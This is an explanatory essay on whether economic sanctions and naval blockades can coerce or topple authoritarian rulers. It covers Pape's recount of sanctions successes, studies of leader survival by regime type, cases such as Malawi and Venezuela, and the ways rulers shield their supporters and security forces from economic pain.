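# Economic sanctions and blockades against regimes that need little citizen cooperation

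## How are sanctions and blockades meant to weaken a ruler?

Economic sanctions are restrictions on trade or finance that one state or group of states (the sender) places on another (the target) for political ends. Researchers have never agreed on a single definition. In *Economic Sanctions and Post-Cold War Conflicts*, the political scientist Bruce Jentleson (2000) proposes one that covers threats as well as acts. It includes two purposes, which are to influence the target's behaviour on matters other than trade and to limit its military capabilities.

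*Economic Sanctions* (Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues, 2024), a review that draws on a database of 1,547 cases since 1950, counts about 600 sanctions programmes in force in 2023, roughly three times as many as ten years earlier. The United States accounts for almost half of the cases in most years. *How Authoritarian Regimes Counter International Sanctions Pressure* (von Soest, 2023) reports that about three-quarters of the countries under United Nations, American or European Union sanctions have authoritarian governments. Voters in sanctioned countries therefore usually cannot remove their ruler, so economic losses have to affect the ruler by some means other than an election.

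### The instruments

Senders usually combine several measures, and the names for them overlap in everyday use.

- Trade sanctions limit what the target can sell to the sender or buy from it. The United States began its pressure on revolutionary Cuba by cutting imports of Cuban sugar, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *What are economic sanctions* recounts.
- An embargo is a ban on all trade with a country, or on all trade in one class of goods, such as arms. The American measures against Cuba soon grew into a total ban.
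- Financial sanctions block payments, loans and investment, or freeze assets abroad. Iran's banks lost access to SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments.
- Targeted sanctions fall on particular people, firms or sectors. By 2023 Vladimir Putin of Russia and Alexander Lukashenko of Belarus both faced asset freezes and travel bans.
- Export controls forbid the sale of particular goods, or require a licence for it, usually because the goods have a military use. In 2006 the UN Security Council urged states to restrict supplies that could serve Iran's nuclear programme.
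- A blockade is the use or threat of force to stop ships or goods from reaching or leaving a country. The US Navy began one against Iranian ports on 13 April 2026 and resumed it on 14 July; on 5 October it redirected its 130th ship, according to Seapower's *CENTCOM Maintains Strict Enforcement of U.S. Blockade Against Iran* (2026).

Complete trade bans, the broadest of the legal measures, have become rare. Felbermayr and colleagues report that they affected about 3% of all pairs of countries in the early 1990s and have affected less than 0.1% since 2003. Those imposing sanctions turned to targeted measures because the UN embargo on Iraq in the 1990s had done great harm to civilians, although the recent sanctions against Iran, Russia and Syria are broad again.

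Blockades and sanctions fall under different branches of law. The United Nations Charter puts the interruption of economic relations in Article 41 and blockade in Article 42, among operations by air, sea and land forces. Sanctions work on people the sender can punish: its own banks and companies, and foreigners who want to keep dealing with them. They give the sender no general right to board a foreign ship on the high seas, as EJIL: Talk!'s *Beyond the Blockaded Area* explains. A tanker owner with no business in the sender's country can therefore keep carrying the target's oil unless a blockade physically stops the tanker.

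In exchange, the blockading state must meet the conditions of the law of war. Huntley (2026) writes in *The Serious but Not Literal Blockade* that there must be an armed conflict, and that the state must announce the blockade, apply it to ships of every flag and make it effective. The requirement of effectiveness developed in customary law during the 18th and 19th centuries. The oldest treaty to contain it, the 1856 Declaration of Paris, requires a force "sufficient really to prevent access to the coast of the enemy" (quoted in *Global Blockades and Unlimited Contraband Lists under the Law of Naval Warfare*, 2026). According to Huntley, the navy need not catch every ship, but a captain who tries to slip through must run a real risk of capture.

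### Three aims

A sender may want the target's ruler to change a policy or lose power. Both are forms of coercion, which works by causing economic pain. A sender may also want to keep the target from doing something, whatever the ruler decides, by withholding the goods it requires. This is denial, and it can work without causing economic pain.

Commentators often confuse coercing a government with weakening its military, which undermines many arguments about whether sanctions "work". In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, the political scientist Robert Pape (1997) separates the two more strictly than most. He reserves the term "economic sanctions" for coercion and calls attempts to weaken an enemy's military potential "economic warfare", which includes the "strategic embargo", the withholding of specific critical goods. For coercion, Pape would measure the target's loss of national product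 over time, and for economic warfare, the change in its military production, so a policy can do well by one standard and badly by the other.

The blockades of 2026 had different aims. *Trump likes a naval blockade* (Finley, Klepper and Toropin, 2026) reports that the Trump administration's stated goal in Cuba was a change of leadership, while it demanded that Iran reopen the Strait of Hormuz, the passage for about a fifth of the world's oil. Huntley writes that blockades in general are meant to keep supplies from an enemy and stop the exports that sustain its forces. A blockade could do both without making the ruler concede or fall.

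Official statements are a poor guide to a sender's aim. Defending human rights is now by far the most common stated objective, and senders have almost stopped declaring that they want to destabilise a regime, but Felbermayr and colleagues caution that public statements may hide the real intention. Changing a policy and removing a ruler can also be hard to separate. A demand for free elections is formally about policy, but a dictator who grants it may lose office. Von Soest finds that such demands regularly meet stern resistance while limited, clearly defined ones fare better, as one would expect if rulers find concessions attractive only when they can survive them.

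### From lost trade to a fallen ruler

Coercion by sanctions depends on a chain of events. Here it is in order, with the people who have to act at each link.

1. The sender cuts trade or finance. Its officials, bankers or sailors have to enforce the cut, and foreign traders have to respect it.
2. The target loses income. Exports shrink, imports cost more and the treasury collects less. This follows without anyone in the target choosing it, though the ruler has a large say in who bears the loss.
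3. Citizens and members of the elite develop a grievance. They have to blame the ruler for their losses, and not the sender.
4. Aggrieved people act. Citizens march or strike; officers, officials and business owners press for a new policy or plot a coup.
5. Soldiers and police decide whether to obey orders to suppress them. Refusal to obey, or going over to the opposition, is defection.
6. The ruler concedes, or loses power.

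Sanctions can also work by shorter routes, though these still require someone in the target to make a decision. The ruler may decide after the second link that the policy is not worth the cost, which is what Pape means by direct coercion. Lost revenue can also weaken the ruler without involving the public. Von Soest points out that it leaves less money for buying the loyalty of the elite and for the army and the repressive apparatus, so the grievance may begin among the people who guard the ruler.

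In Iran, only some of the steps in this chain occurred. Babak RezaeeDaryakenari's *The Paradox of Economic Sanctions Against Non-Democratic Regimes*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, describes an analysis of Iranian household spending from 1991 to 2021. When sanctions tightened, families replaced red meat with bread and other cheap food. Poor households suffered most, while richer ones, which were probably closer to the state, barely noticed. People lost income, resented it and protested, especially after the United States reimposed sanctions in 2018. But the government brutally repressed the protests, and opposition politicians and activists inside the country did not join them.

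Another reason for that last failure, according to RezaeeDaryakenari, is that people tend to rally behind their government against a foreign threat. The evidence is a study of nearly two million tweets by more than 1,000 prominent Iranian users, which found that comprehensive sanctions moved even moderate critics closer to the government. However, prominent Twitter users are not a representative sample of a nation, and von Soest reads recent experiments as showing that external pressure alone rarely produces a rally. Of the two reasons, repression has the stronger evidence.

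It is also uncertain whether hardship brings people onto the streets in the first place. Research on sanctions and protest is inconclusive, von Soest reports, and people's estimate of their chance of success seems to matter at least as much as deprivation. That estimate surely depends in part on whether the police will shoot. The fourth link therefore depends partly on the fifth, because citizens who expect the security forces to stay loyal have less reason to march.

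Sanctions can still work as intended. The same Iranian government negotiated under broad multilateral sanctions and signed the nuclear agreement of 2015, and RezaeeDaryakenari credits the pressure with part of that result. Scholars disagree widely about how often sanctions succeed; Pape accepts only 5 of the 40 cases that an earlier study had counted as successes.

Denial involves far fewer steps. The sender withholds a good, the target uses up its stock, and some activity slows or stops. This does not require citizens to blame the ruler or soldiers to disobey, but it still depends on the choices of sellers, smugglers and customs officers, and the target's engineers may find a substitute.

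### Rule by cooperation

The hope that economic pain can bring down a dictator rests on an older idea, that rulers depend on other people's cooperation. Its best-known advocate is Gene Sharp, an American scholar of nonviolent action. Sharp (1990), in *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle*, argues that a ruler's power comes from outside the ruler, from six sources: authority, the number of people who obey and assist, their skills and knowledge, intangible factors such as habits of obedience, material resources, and the means of punishment. All six depend on cooperation, which people can withhold. Workers can stop work, officials can ignore instructions, and soldiers can become lax or mutiny. A ruler who tightens control still depends on cooperation, because detailed control takes more helpers.

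In Sharp's account, resistance from within a country requires large numbers of people to withdraw their cooperation, persist under repression, and act through organisations of their own, because a ruler can deal with isolated individuals one at a time. Sanctions may give people a motive to resist, but they create none of these conditions, and a family that spends its day looking for affordable food may have less time to organise than before.

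Martin (1989), in a sympathetic review titled *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power*, argues that Sharp's division of society into ruler and subjects is too simple. Status, pay and ethnicity divide workers, some workers owe the regime favours, and nearly everyone in a bureaucracy has both superiors and subordinates. Martin also observes that Sharp leaves out technology, which can make it easier or harder for people to withhold support. For instance, a community that can feed itself can resist more easily than one that relies on distant suppliers.

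A blunter objection is that withdrawing consent is useless if the ruler kills those who withdraw it. The Oxford International Encyclopedia of Peace's *Power in Nonviolence Theory* answers that the ruler also needs the consent of the police, soldiers, prison guards and executioners, and of the people who feed, clothe and arm them. This is a good answer for every dictatorship so far, but it holds only if killing and guarding require people.

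The philosopher Hannah Arendt considered how that premise might fail. She writes in "On Violence" that even a totalitarian ruler needs a secret police and its informers. Her one exception is a ruler with "robot soldiers", which might let one man at a push button destroy whomever he pleased. The Hannah Arendt Center's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013) reprints the passage, and *Artificial Intelligence and Total Domination* (Berkowitz, 2022) applies it to artificial intelligence and drones.

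### Two ways to need fewer people

Many rulers already need their citizens less because they live on external revenue (income from oil, trade taxes or foreign aid). An income tax requires millions of people to work and report what they earn, and a large staff to collect it, while an oil terminal requires some engineers, some guards and a foreign buyer. A ruler with such an income can let much of the economy decay and still pay the army, so a general strike or a ruined middle class is less of a threat.

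Sanctions and blockades can cut a ruler's external revenue, and how much this hurts depends on whom the ruler has to keep content. In a personalist regime, one person controls offices and policy and keeps supporters mainly through favours and money. In a single-party regime, a ruling party controls appointments and policy, and its organisation can outlast any one leader. In a military regime, the officer corps governs, and the leader answers to fellow officers. Escribà-Folch and Wright argue in *Dealing with tyranny* (2010) that personalist rulers and monarchs are more sensitive to losing external revenue than single-party or military rulers, because they use it to fund patronage.

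External revenue, however, does not stop soldiers from refusing to fire. A ruler would need automated coercion for that, meaning surveillance, policing and armed force that machines carry out with few people in a position to refuse orders. This is only partly possible so far, because people still operate, supply and repair the machines. If it became possible on a large scale, it would remove the fifth link of the chain and weaken the fourth, since protesters could no longer hope to win over the troops in front of them.

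Replacing people with machines would not make the ruler self-sufficient. On Sharp's account, power always comes from outside the ruler, and machines would only change where it comes from. Soldiers can eat local food and march with old rifles, but drones, cameras and the computers that run them need electricity, spare parts and chips. The people who make those things may live in another country, where they are subject to the sanctioning country's laws but out of reach of the ruler's police. The ruler can use oil money to buy from them only as long as they are willing and able to sell. If the people who might have refused to cooperate are no longer needed, outside pressure may lose its hold on the ruler, or it may gain a new one through the goods the machines need.

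## How often do authoritarian rulers fall under sanctions, and which kinds fall?

Most figures for how often sanctions succeed go back to *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, in which Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott counted 40 successes in 115 cases between 1914 and 1990, about a third. Before the book first appeared in 1985, most scholars thought sanctions were much less effective than military force. A success rate of a third made sanctions look like a credible alternative to war. Robert Pape reviewed the 40 successes in 1997 and accepted only five of them.

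The two counts differ so much because they define success differently. Neither measures how often dictators fall, since many of the cases concerned smaller issues and some of the targets were democracies. The dispute is still relevant because most later research on the fall of rulers uses the same list of cases or the same standards of success.

### Forty successes or five

Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott gave each case two marks from 1 to 4. As Jentleson describes the method, one mark measured how far the sender got what it wanted and the other how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the marks and counted the case as a success if the result was 9 or more. A somewhat successful result with a modest contribution from sanctions (3 times 3) therefore counts as a success, but a complete victory with a minor contribution (4 times 2) does not. Jentleson objects mainly to the evidence behind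 the marks, which he calls limited, unsystematic and mostly second-hand.

Sanctions meant to destabilise a government succeeded in 11 of 21 attempts (52%), the best rate for any aim. Sanctions meant to obtain a modest change of policy, for example on human rights, succeeded in 17 of 51 (33%). Taken at face value, these results mean that it is easier to destabilise a government than to obtain a modest change in its policy, which is odd.

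Pape argues that something other than sanctions brought the governments down. He credits sanctions with a success only if the target conceded a significant part of what the sender demanded, the sanctions or the threat of them came before the concession, and no other explanation is more credible. Where a sender used both economic and military pressure, he looks at the timing. If a ruler held out for years under sanctions and gave way soon after a military threat, Pape credits the threat.

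By these standards, force decided 18 of the 40 cases. Six targets conceded nothing until they lost a war. Indian troops took Hyderabad in four days in 1948, and Biafra held out for two and a half years until 200,000 Nigerian soldiers overran it. Seven more gave in to a military threat. One was Greece in 1925, where the League of Nations had rejected economic sanctions and sent ships instead. In the remaining five, a coup sponsored by the United States overthrew the government. In 1963, American officials told the South Vietnamese generals plotting against President Ngo Dinh Diem that they would not oppose a coup and would support the government that followed.

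Pape rejects another 17 cases for other reasons. In eight, the target never made the concession. For example, the Arab oil embargo of 1973 did not change American or Dutch policy towards Israel, and Brazil cancelled its military aid agreement with the United States in 1977 before Washington could use the aid as leverage. Six were trade disputes. Pape excludes these because a government in a trade dispute only has to work out which choice will make it richer, while a government under sanctions has to decide whether a political goal is worth the money. In the other three, he could not tell what caused the outcome.

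According to The Wilson Quarterly's *The Sanctions Dud*, a summary of Pape's article, three of the remaining five cases concerned trivial matters, such as Canada's decision in 1979 not to move its embassy in Israel to Jerusalem. In the fourth, the United States and Canada persuaded South Korea not to buy a plant for reprocessing nuclear fuel. Only the fifth involved a ruler losing power. India put sanctions on Nepal in 1989 after Nepal had bought anti-aircraft guns from China, and the king gave up power to a pro-democratic government that agreed to consult India on defence.

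Pape's objections most weaken the category relevant here, the 11 governments that sanctions had supposedly destabilised. He attributes the fall or surrender of nine of them to force: the five coups, Tanzania's invasion of Uganda, guerrilla wars in Nicaragua and Rhodesia, and the threat of an American invasion of the Dominican Republic. The small economic losses support him. By the original study's estimates, the median loss among the 11 was 1.9% of national product. In South Vietnam it was 0.3%, which seems too small to explain the government's overthrow.

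The two remaining cases are Finland in 1958, which was a democracy, and Lesotho. Lesotho's authoritarian prime minister fell to a coup in January 1986, a few weeks after South Africa closed the border around the country. Nepal and Lesotho are both landlocked and depended heavily on the neighbour that cut them off, so they had few other places to buy from. That makes them unusual in this list, since most targets could trade with someone else, but two cases are very weak evidence.

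### What the recount leaves out

Some of Pape's verdicts are open to challenge. He attributes the British and French retreat from Suez in 1956 to a Soviet nuclear threat, citing evidence that the British prime minister, Anthony Eden, feared a general nuclear war. Many historians give more weight to financial pressure from the United States, which refused to support the falling pound. Pape also gives sanctions no credit for a coup if the sender encouraged the plotters directly. This rule is defensible but probably harsh, because one way sanctions are supposed to work is by leading officers to plot against their ruler, and a foreign government may find more willing plotters in an army that has not been paid.

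Pape's total of five successes is also best read as a minimum. He re-examined the 40 cases counted as successes but not the 75 counted as failures, so his recount could only lower the total. Jentleson points out that failures can be miscounted too. Sanctions may have hurt the target as intended while another part of the sender's policy failed, or they might have worked if the sender had applied them competently. Lists of cases also tend to omit those in which a threat was enough.

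Elliott replied to Pape in the same journal in 1998 that he had refuted a claim the book never made. She and her co-authors had asked whether sanctions contributed to an outcome, often alongside force, not whether they could replace force. That describes the scoring fairly, and their question is the useful one for a government that has already decided to fight. A government that hopes sanctions will spare it a war needs to ask, as Pape did, whether they can replace force, and the answer is discouraging when the goal is to bring down a ruler.

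The third edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (2007) is more pessimistic than earlier editions. It puts the success rate for a broader category, "regime change and democratization", at about 30%, compared with 34% for all cases. *Targeting Autocrats* (Oechslin 2011) uses the same data but counts 65% of 187 episodes up to 2000 as complete failures. Among the 46% of episodes that aimed at regime change and democratization, 80% failed completely.

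For regime change, a success rate of 30% and a complete failure rate of 80% cannot both describe the same set of cases. The overall figures of 34% and 65% are compatible, since they add up to nearly 100%. "Complete failure" therefore seems to mean any case that scored below 9, even if the sender gained something. If so, most of the disagreement about regime change must come from which episodes belong in that category. Oechslin's percentages also imply that sanctions with other aims failed only about half the time. On either count, removing or democratising a regime is among the harder goals to achieve with sanctions, contrary to what the 1990 edition suggested.

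The sanctions that failed do not seem to have failed because they were mild. Oechslin finds that growth in income per head was lower during 23 attempts to democratise an autocracy than before them, although a difference that large would occur by chance about one time in nine. In Haiti, income per head shrank by almost 10% a year after the coup of 1991, but the officers who had seized power stayed until an American military operation removed them in September 1994. Saddam Hussein stayed in power through 13 years of sanctions on Iraq, until an invasion removed him.

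### The case of Venezuela

Whether Venezuela counts as a case of a ruler falling under sanctions depends on the rules for counting. The United States cut its government off from American lenders in 2017 and from most of its American oil trade in 2019. President Nicolás Maduro stayed in office through the loss of revenue, the nationwide blackouts of 2019 and a disputed election in 2024. In January 2026 US forces captured him in Caracas and flew him to New York to stand trial. His vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over, and most of the governing elite kept their posts.

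Under Pape's rules this would be a failure, since a ruler whom foreign soldiers have to carry off has not conceded anything. Under the scoring system that Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott used, it could be a failure or a success. If the aim was to remove Maduro, the result deserves a 4. The scorer then multiplies that by 2 if sanctions made a minor contribution, which gives 8 and a failure, or by 3 if the contribution was modest, which gives 12 and a success. Years of lost oil income had surely weakened the Venezuelan state, but nobody can show that the raid would have gone differently without them, so the choice between "minor" and "modest" is close to a matter of taste. If the aim was democracy, the result deserves a much lower mark, because the government that Maduro had led was still in place.

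A researcher could avoid these questions by recording only whether rulers under sanctions lose office, which would count Maduro as one who did. The data would be more consistent, but they would credit sanctions with a removal carried out by a commando raid. One such case among hundreds would distort the results little. The distortion would be greater if senders tended to use sanctions and force against the same rulers, as the 18 cases on Pape's list suggest they do.

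### Comparing rulers with and without sanctions

Statistical studies of leader survival compare how often leaders lose office in years with and without sanctions, without trying to explain each fall. Marinov (2005), in *Do Economic Sanctions Destabilize Country Leaders?*, made this comparison across many countries and years and found that economic pressure does destabilise the leaders it targets. Marinov argues that this matters even when the sender only wants a policy change, because coercion cannot succeed unless it puts the leader's position at risk. The study uses the list of cases by Hufbauer and colleagues but does not rely on their success scores, so most of Pape's criticism does not affect it.

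Selection bias makes it hard to tell whether sanctions cause rulers to fall. Governments often impose sanctions just after a coup, a stolen election or a massacre of protesters, when the ruler may be in danger anyway.

An invented example shows how large the resulting error can be. Suppose there are 200 dictators. Half are shaky, with a 20% chance of falling in any year, and half are secure, with a 5% chance. Suppose also that sanctions have no effect, and that senders impose them on 60 of the shaky rulers and 20 of the secure ones.

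| | Under sanctions | Not under sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Shaky rulers | 12 of 60 fall | 8 of 40 fall |
| Secure rulers | 1 of 20 falls | 4 of 80 fall |
| All rulers | 13 of 80 fall (16%) | 12 of 120 fall (10%) |

Within each group, a ruler's risk of falling is the same with and without sanctions. A researcher who saw only the bottom row would wrongly conclude that sanctions raise that risk by more than half.

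The error can also run the other way. Shaky rulers may give in as soon as they are threatened, leaving senders to impose sanctions mainly on secure ones. Suppose sanctions now add 5 percentage points to every target's risk, and senders impose them on 20 shaky rulers and 60 secure ones. About 14% of the rulers under sanctions fall in a year, compared with 15% of the others. Sanctions therefore appear to have no effect, or even to protect rulers, although they raise the risk for every target.

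*Hazards or Hassles* (Licht 2015) tries to correct for this by allowing leaders who face threats of sanctions, actual sanctions or neither to start out with different risks. It finds a considerably smaller effect than earlier work had suggested and concludes that sanctions rarely destabilise their targets. It is the better guide of the two because it addresses the most obvious flaw in a simple comparison. But the correction depends on measuring how insecure each ruler was beforehand, and outsiders often misjudge this, as when dictatorships that looked solid have collapsed within weeks.

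Licht also changed what counts as a fall. An exit that follows the rules may be a defeat or a planned retirement. Of the 928 departures in the data, Licht counts 641 as failures, meaning that the leader lost power irregularly, under severe political pressure or to a challenger. About a third of the 672 departures that followed the country's normal procedures were not failures in this sense, so a study that counts every such exit as a sign of instability will overstate instability.

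### Personal rulers, parties and juntas

An average over all leaders can hide large differences between them. Personalist rulers, ruling parties and juntas stay in power by different means, so the same sanctions may affect them differently. Abel Escribà-Folch and Joseph Wright tested this in *Dealing with tyranny* with data on dictatorships from 1960 to 1997, covering 2,807 country-years (one country observed for one year).

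The table gives their estimates of a ruler's yearly chance of losing power. The last column converts these into the chance of losing power within five years, assuming for simplicity that the yearly chance stays the same.

| Type of regime | Yearly chance without sanctions | Yearly chance with sanctions | Chance within five years, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalist rulers and monarchs | 4.3% | 9.3% | 20% and 39% |
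| Single-party regimes | 6.1% | 5.6% | 27% and 25% |
| Military regimes | 19.2% | 12.2% | 66% and 48% |

Sanctions more than double the risk that personalist rulers and monarchs lose power. Even so, about six in ten would still be in power after five years of sanctions. A government that counts on sanctions to bring down such a ruler will probably not see it happen within one president's or prime minister's term.

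In single-party regimes the difference is too small to be meaningful. Military rulers are the most likely to lose power in both columns. *Sanctions Effectiveness, Development and Regime Type* (Portela and Mora-Sanguinetti, 2026) summarises an explanation by Barbara Geddes, the political scientist whose classification most of this research uses. Officers will often give up government to keep the army united. Factions in a ruling party do better by cooperating than by splitting. Personalist rulers face fewer internal splits but are vulnerable to violent overthrow.

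The safer reading of the last row is that military rulers often fall and that sanctions do not visibly hasten their fall. The drop does not show that sanctions protect juntas, because some of it could come from selection, as in the second invented example, if the juntas that senders punish are the ones with a firm grip on the country.

Escribà-Folch and Wright argue that this pattern arises because personalist rulers and monarchs depend on external revenue, and the data on public finances fit this explanation. Under foreign pressure, personalist rulers usually cut productive spending deeply, for example on public employment and capital goods. Single-party and military regimes raised more tax at home and shifted spending towards repression and buying support.

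A ruling party with branches in every district already has much of the staff and records it needs to raise taxes in a recession. A ruler who has relied on aid and customs duties for twenty years may never have acquired either, and cannot do so in the few months before the army's pay falls behind.

The evidence for these percentages is statistically weak, partly because such rulers seldom fall. At a yearly risk of 4.3%, a personalist ruler loses power about once in 23 years, so the estimate for the years under sanctions depends on a modest number of falls. A few that had other causes could change it noticeably.

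Escribà-Folch and Wright find that in personalist regimes, sanctions make both regular changes of ruler and irregular ones, such as coups, more likely. Licht's point about exits applies here too, because a regular change may be an orderly succession that the old ruler arranged. The result for irregular changes is therefore more convincing, since rulers rarely choose to leave that way.

Portela and Mora-Sanguinetti report that Dursun Peksen, using a different collection of sanctions cases, found personalist regimes about as responsive to sanctions as democracies, and military and single-party regimes more resistant. Peksen measured whether the target gave in to the sender's demands, not whether the ruler fell, so it is reassuring that both measures point to the same type of regime.

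### When income from abroad is a weakness

If Escribà-Folch and Wright are right, rulers who lived on external revenue needed their citizens less, but were easier to hurt from outside for the same reason. Foreign governments could stop the payments without winning over any citizens, and the rulers had no tax system to replace the lost revenue.

Malawi comes closest to a pure example. Hastings Banda had ruled the country since independence in 1964 and kept ministers, members of parliament and local chiefs loyal with favours, as Portela and Mora-Sanguinetti recount. In March 1992 the country's Catholic bishops called for greater freedom, and protests spread. After the government cracked down, donors agreed in April to suspend aid until it carried out democratic reforms. Foreign exchange ran short, the currency lost 22% of its value and the economy shrank by more than 7%. Banda asked China and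 North Korea for help but got none. In October he announced a referendum on allowing other parties, which 63% of voters supported. In May 1994 he lost the presidential election and handed over power.

Banda faced other pressures besides the loss of aid. The protests had begun before the donors acted, and a severe drought in southern Africa in 1992 must have caused part of the economic collapse. Still, the case shows that a ruler who depends on patronage can lose power quickly when a few foreign governments stop funding it and nobody replaces them. Power changed hands two years after the donors suspended aid.

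To see whether Malawi was typical, Portela and Mora-Sanguinetti assembled 309 sanctions episodes from 1990 to 2018. Unlike most such datasets, theirs treats aid suspensions as a separate category. They deliberately use a lenient definition of success, requiring only that the target concede part of what the sender wants. A case can count as a success even if the ruler releases some prisoners and stays in power for another ten years, so the results are only indirect evidence about whether rulers fall.

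Allowing for income per head, the estimated chance of such a concession is about 29 percentage points lower in single-party regimes and 23 points lower in military ones. For personalist regimes the estimate is 4 points lower, too little to distinguish from zero. This ranking matches the one from 1960 to 1997, but the support it adds is weaker than it looks. The paper's summary says personalist regimes have difficulty withstanding sanctions, while the figures show only that they have no special resistance. The resistance of military regimes also disappears under another researcher's classification of regimes. The findings on monarchies conflict with those of Escribà-Folch and Wright, because here monarchies appear highly resistant to cuts in aid. But the collection contains only six episodes with monarchies, too few to support much of a conclusion.

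Across all sanctions, Portela and Mora-Sanguinetti find that richer targets concede less often. Each additional $1,000 of income per head is associated with a chance of concession about 1.5 percentage points lower. Among the 83 aid suspensions they could analyse, there is no such pattern. Their explanation is that traders elsewhere can profit by buying the goods a sanctioning country no longer buys, whereas replacing suspended aid means giving money away, which few governments will do without a strong political reason.

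One of their results does not fit so well. Targets that receive more aid are less likely to concede, by roughly 10 to 14 points for each additional billion dollars a year across all types of sanctions. If dependence on aid simply made a ruler weak, these targets should be more likely to concede. Perhaps the largest recipients are countries that some donor needs as an ally, and their rulers know it. In that case a ruler's weakness would depend less on the amount of foreign money than on whether all the donors are willing to stop paying at once.

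*Aid Sanctions and Hybrid Regimes* (Portela and Mora-Sanguinetti, 2026), a companion article by the same two researchers, compares full dictatorships with hybrid regimes. Hybrid regimes hold regular elections and have some opposition in parliament, but they repeatedly violate civil rights and place few limits on the chief executive. They make up about two-thirds of the episodes (199 of 305) and are significantly more vulnerable to sanctions than full dictatorships. Suspending aid works on them at least as well as economic sanctions do.

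Average success rates are therefore a poor guide to how well sanctions work against the most repressive governments. A hybrid regime has opposition parties, courts and newspapers through which economic discontent can turn into political pressure, while a closed dictatorship has shut most of these down. If two-thirds of the cases come from hybrid regimes, the average success rate is higher than the rate against closed dictatorships. The second article uses the same set of episodes as the first, so its agreement on aid and wealth is not independent confirmation.

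The larger datasets are not enough to answer the question either. The Global Sanctions Data Base, which Felbermayr and colleagues used, covers many more episodes and runs to 2023, but Portela and Mora-Sanguinetti note that it omits aid suspensions, where a sender can cut a ruler's income most cleanly. Their own data include these suspensions but end in 2018, before the United States sanctioned Venezuela's oil exports and before the sanctions that followed Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

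Oil is the most important exception to the pattern. In later work cited by Portela and Mora-Sanguinetti, Escribà-Folch and Wright found that dictatorships with oil revenue withstand sanctions whatever their regime type, although the argument so far implies that they should be easy to hurt. The likely reason is that oil, like other trade but unlike aid, can be redirected. Rulers can sell it to other buyers, if necessary at a discount and through smugglers, so they lose only part of the price.

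## How do rulers keep economic pain away from themselves and their security forces?

Even when sanctions cut a ruler's income, the government still decides whose salary to pay, who may import petrol and which hospitals get medicine. Insulation means using those decisions to shift losses from supporters and security forces onto other people. If it works, the people who could remove the ruler don't become poorer even though the country does.

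### Cutting other people's share and profiting from scarcity

The simplest method is to cut spending on people who cannot threaten the ruler. Suppose a government spends $30 million a year on soldiers and police, $20 million on favours for supporters, and $50 million on roads, schools and clinics. If sanctions cost it $30 million a year, it can cut spending on roads, schools and clinics by 60% and leave the rest of the budget unchanged. It would have to cut spending on its security forces or supporters only if it lost more than $50 million.

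The deep cuts in productive spending that Escribà-Folch and Wright found in personalist regimes fit this pattern. Syria's government cut subsidies on oil products, which sharply raised the cost of living. Von Soest observes that governments under sanctions regularly direct what they have left to well-connected businesspeople and loyal groups. Haiti's military rulers even increased political spending after their 1991 coup. Mertens reports that they created extra government posts for opponents of the president they had overthrown (*Economic Sanctions in a Dictatorship Model*, 2000).

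Sanctions can also raise a ruler's income. A trade ban makes imports scarce, and whoever can still bring them in keeps the difference between the foreign price and the local one. The invented figures below are for a ruler who taxes sugar imports in normal times and whose family controls the smuggling under sanctions.

| | Sugar imported | Cost per tonne | Local price per tonne | Ruler's income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
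| No sanctions | 1,000 tonnes | $500 | $550 | $50,000 in tax |
| Weakly enforced sanctions | 400 tonnes | $600 | $1,000 | $160,000 in profit |
| Strictly enforced sanctions | 20 tonnes | $1,500 | $2,500 | $20,000 in profit |

Weak enforcement more than triples the ruler's income from sugar, while citizens get less than half as much sugar and pay nearly twice the price for it. Strict enforcement hurts citizens even more, but it also hurts the ruler.

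A dictator could create the same scarcity without sanctions by restricting imports. Mertens explains that few do so on this scale because the regime would have to pay for enforcement and would get the blame. Under sanctions, foreigners pay for enforcement and get the blame instead. In Yugoslavia in the 1990s, smuggled petrol enriched criminal networks, and the government revived state monopolies and chose which industries would receive subsidies, which gave business owners a reason to support it.

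### Blame, emigration and repression

Some people will still be angry, and a ruler can try to direct their anger abroad. In *Claims to legitimacy count*, Grauvogel and von Soest (2014) examined sanctions from 1990 to 2011, looking for combinations of conditions that go together with an outcome. They found that sanctions strengthened authoritarian rule where the regime had a strong claim to legitimacy and the country had few economic and social ties to the sender. Such claims often come from a revolution or a war of liberation. Von Soest's examples are China, Cuba, Iran, Venezuela and Zimbabwe. A government that has justified itself mainly by economic performance is more vulnerable, because sanctions damage the economy.

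This effect is easy to overstate. Vladimir Putin's approval ratings rose sharply in 2014, when Western governments were imposing sanctions, but research cited by von Soest attributes the rise to the annexation of Crimea itself. A survey experiment in Venezuela suggests that governments that impose sanctions also have some influence over the effect. People found foreign pressure more legitimate when they believed it was aimed at the governing elite and meant to improve human rights.

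Rulers can also let their opponents leave. Mertens notes that much of the professional middle class fled Yugoslavia. *Targeted Sanctions Against Authoritarian Elites* (Wong, Grauvogel and Marinov, 2026) cites research by Nicolás Idrobo that links sanctions to waves of emigration among opposition supporters. Nearly eight million people have left Venezuela, and fewer than 70,000 of those abroad could vote in the disputed 2024 election. Most emigrants were escaping an economic collapse that began before the 2017 sanctions, so sanctions explain only part of the exodus. It still removed millions of discontented people who could have protested or voted at home, and many of them now send money back.

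A ruler can use force against those who stay and protest. Reed Wood (2008), in *A Hand upon the Throat of the Nation*, found that governments became more repressive under sanctions between 1976 and 2001. Dursun Peksen and Cooper Drury (2010), in *Coercive or Corrosive*, found that sanctions reduced democratic freedoms, and that comprehensive sanctions reduced them more than limited ones. Selection bias may account for some of this association. Still, von Soest considers the evidence on repression solid and reports that the association also holds for targeted sanctions.

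The long-run evidence is a little more encouraging. Christian von Soest and Michael Wahman found that sanctions meant to promote democracy were followed, on average, by slightly higher levels of democracy. Personalist rulers with weak institutions are also less able to organise repression.

### A model in which sanctions can strengthen a dictator

These methods affect one another. Poverty, for example, may make people angrier but also easier to control. *International Economic Sanctions Against a Dictator* (Kaempfer, Lowenberg and Mertens, 2004) combines several of these methods in one model, adapted from the economist Ronald Wintrobe. Mertens's 2000 paper, an earlier version of this work, sets out the algebra.

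In the model, a dictator produces power from loyalty and repression. He gains loyalty by handing out favours, contracts and jobs, and represses through police, courts and prisons. He spends part of his budget on personal consumption and the rest on the cheapest mix of loyalty and repression. Sanctions matter only through their effect on his budget and on the prices of loyalty and repression.

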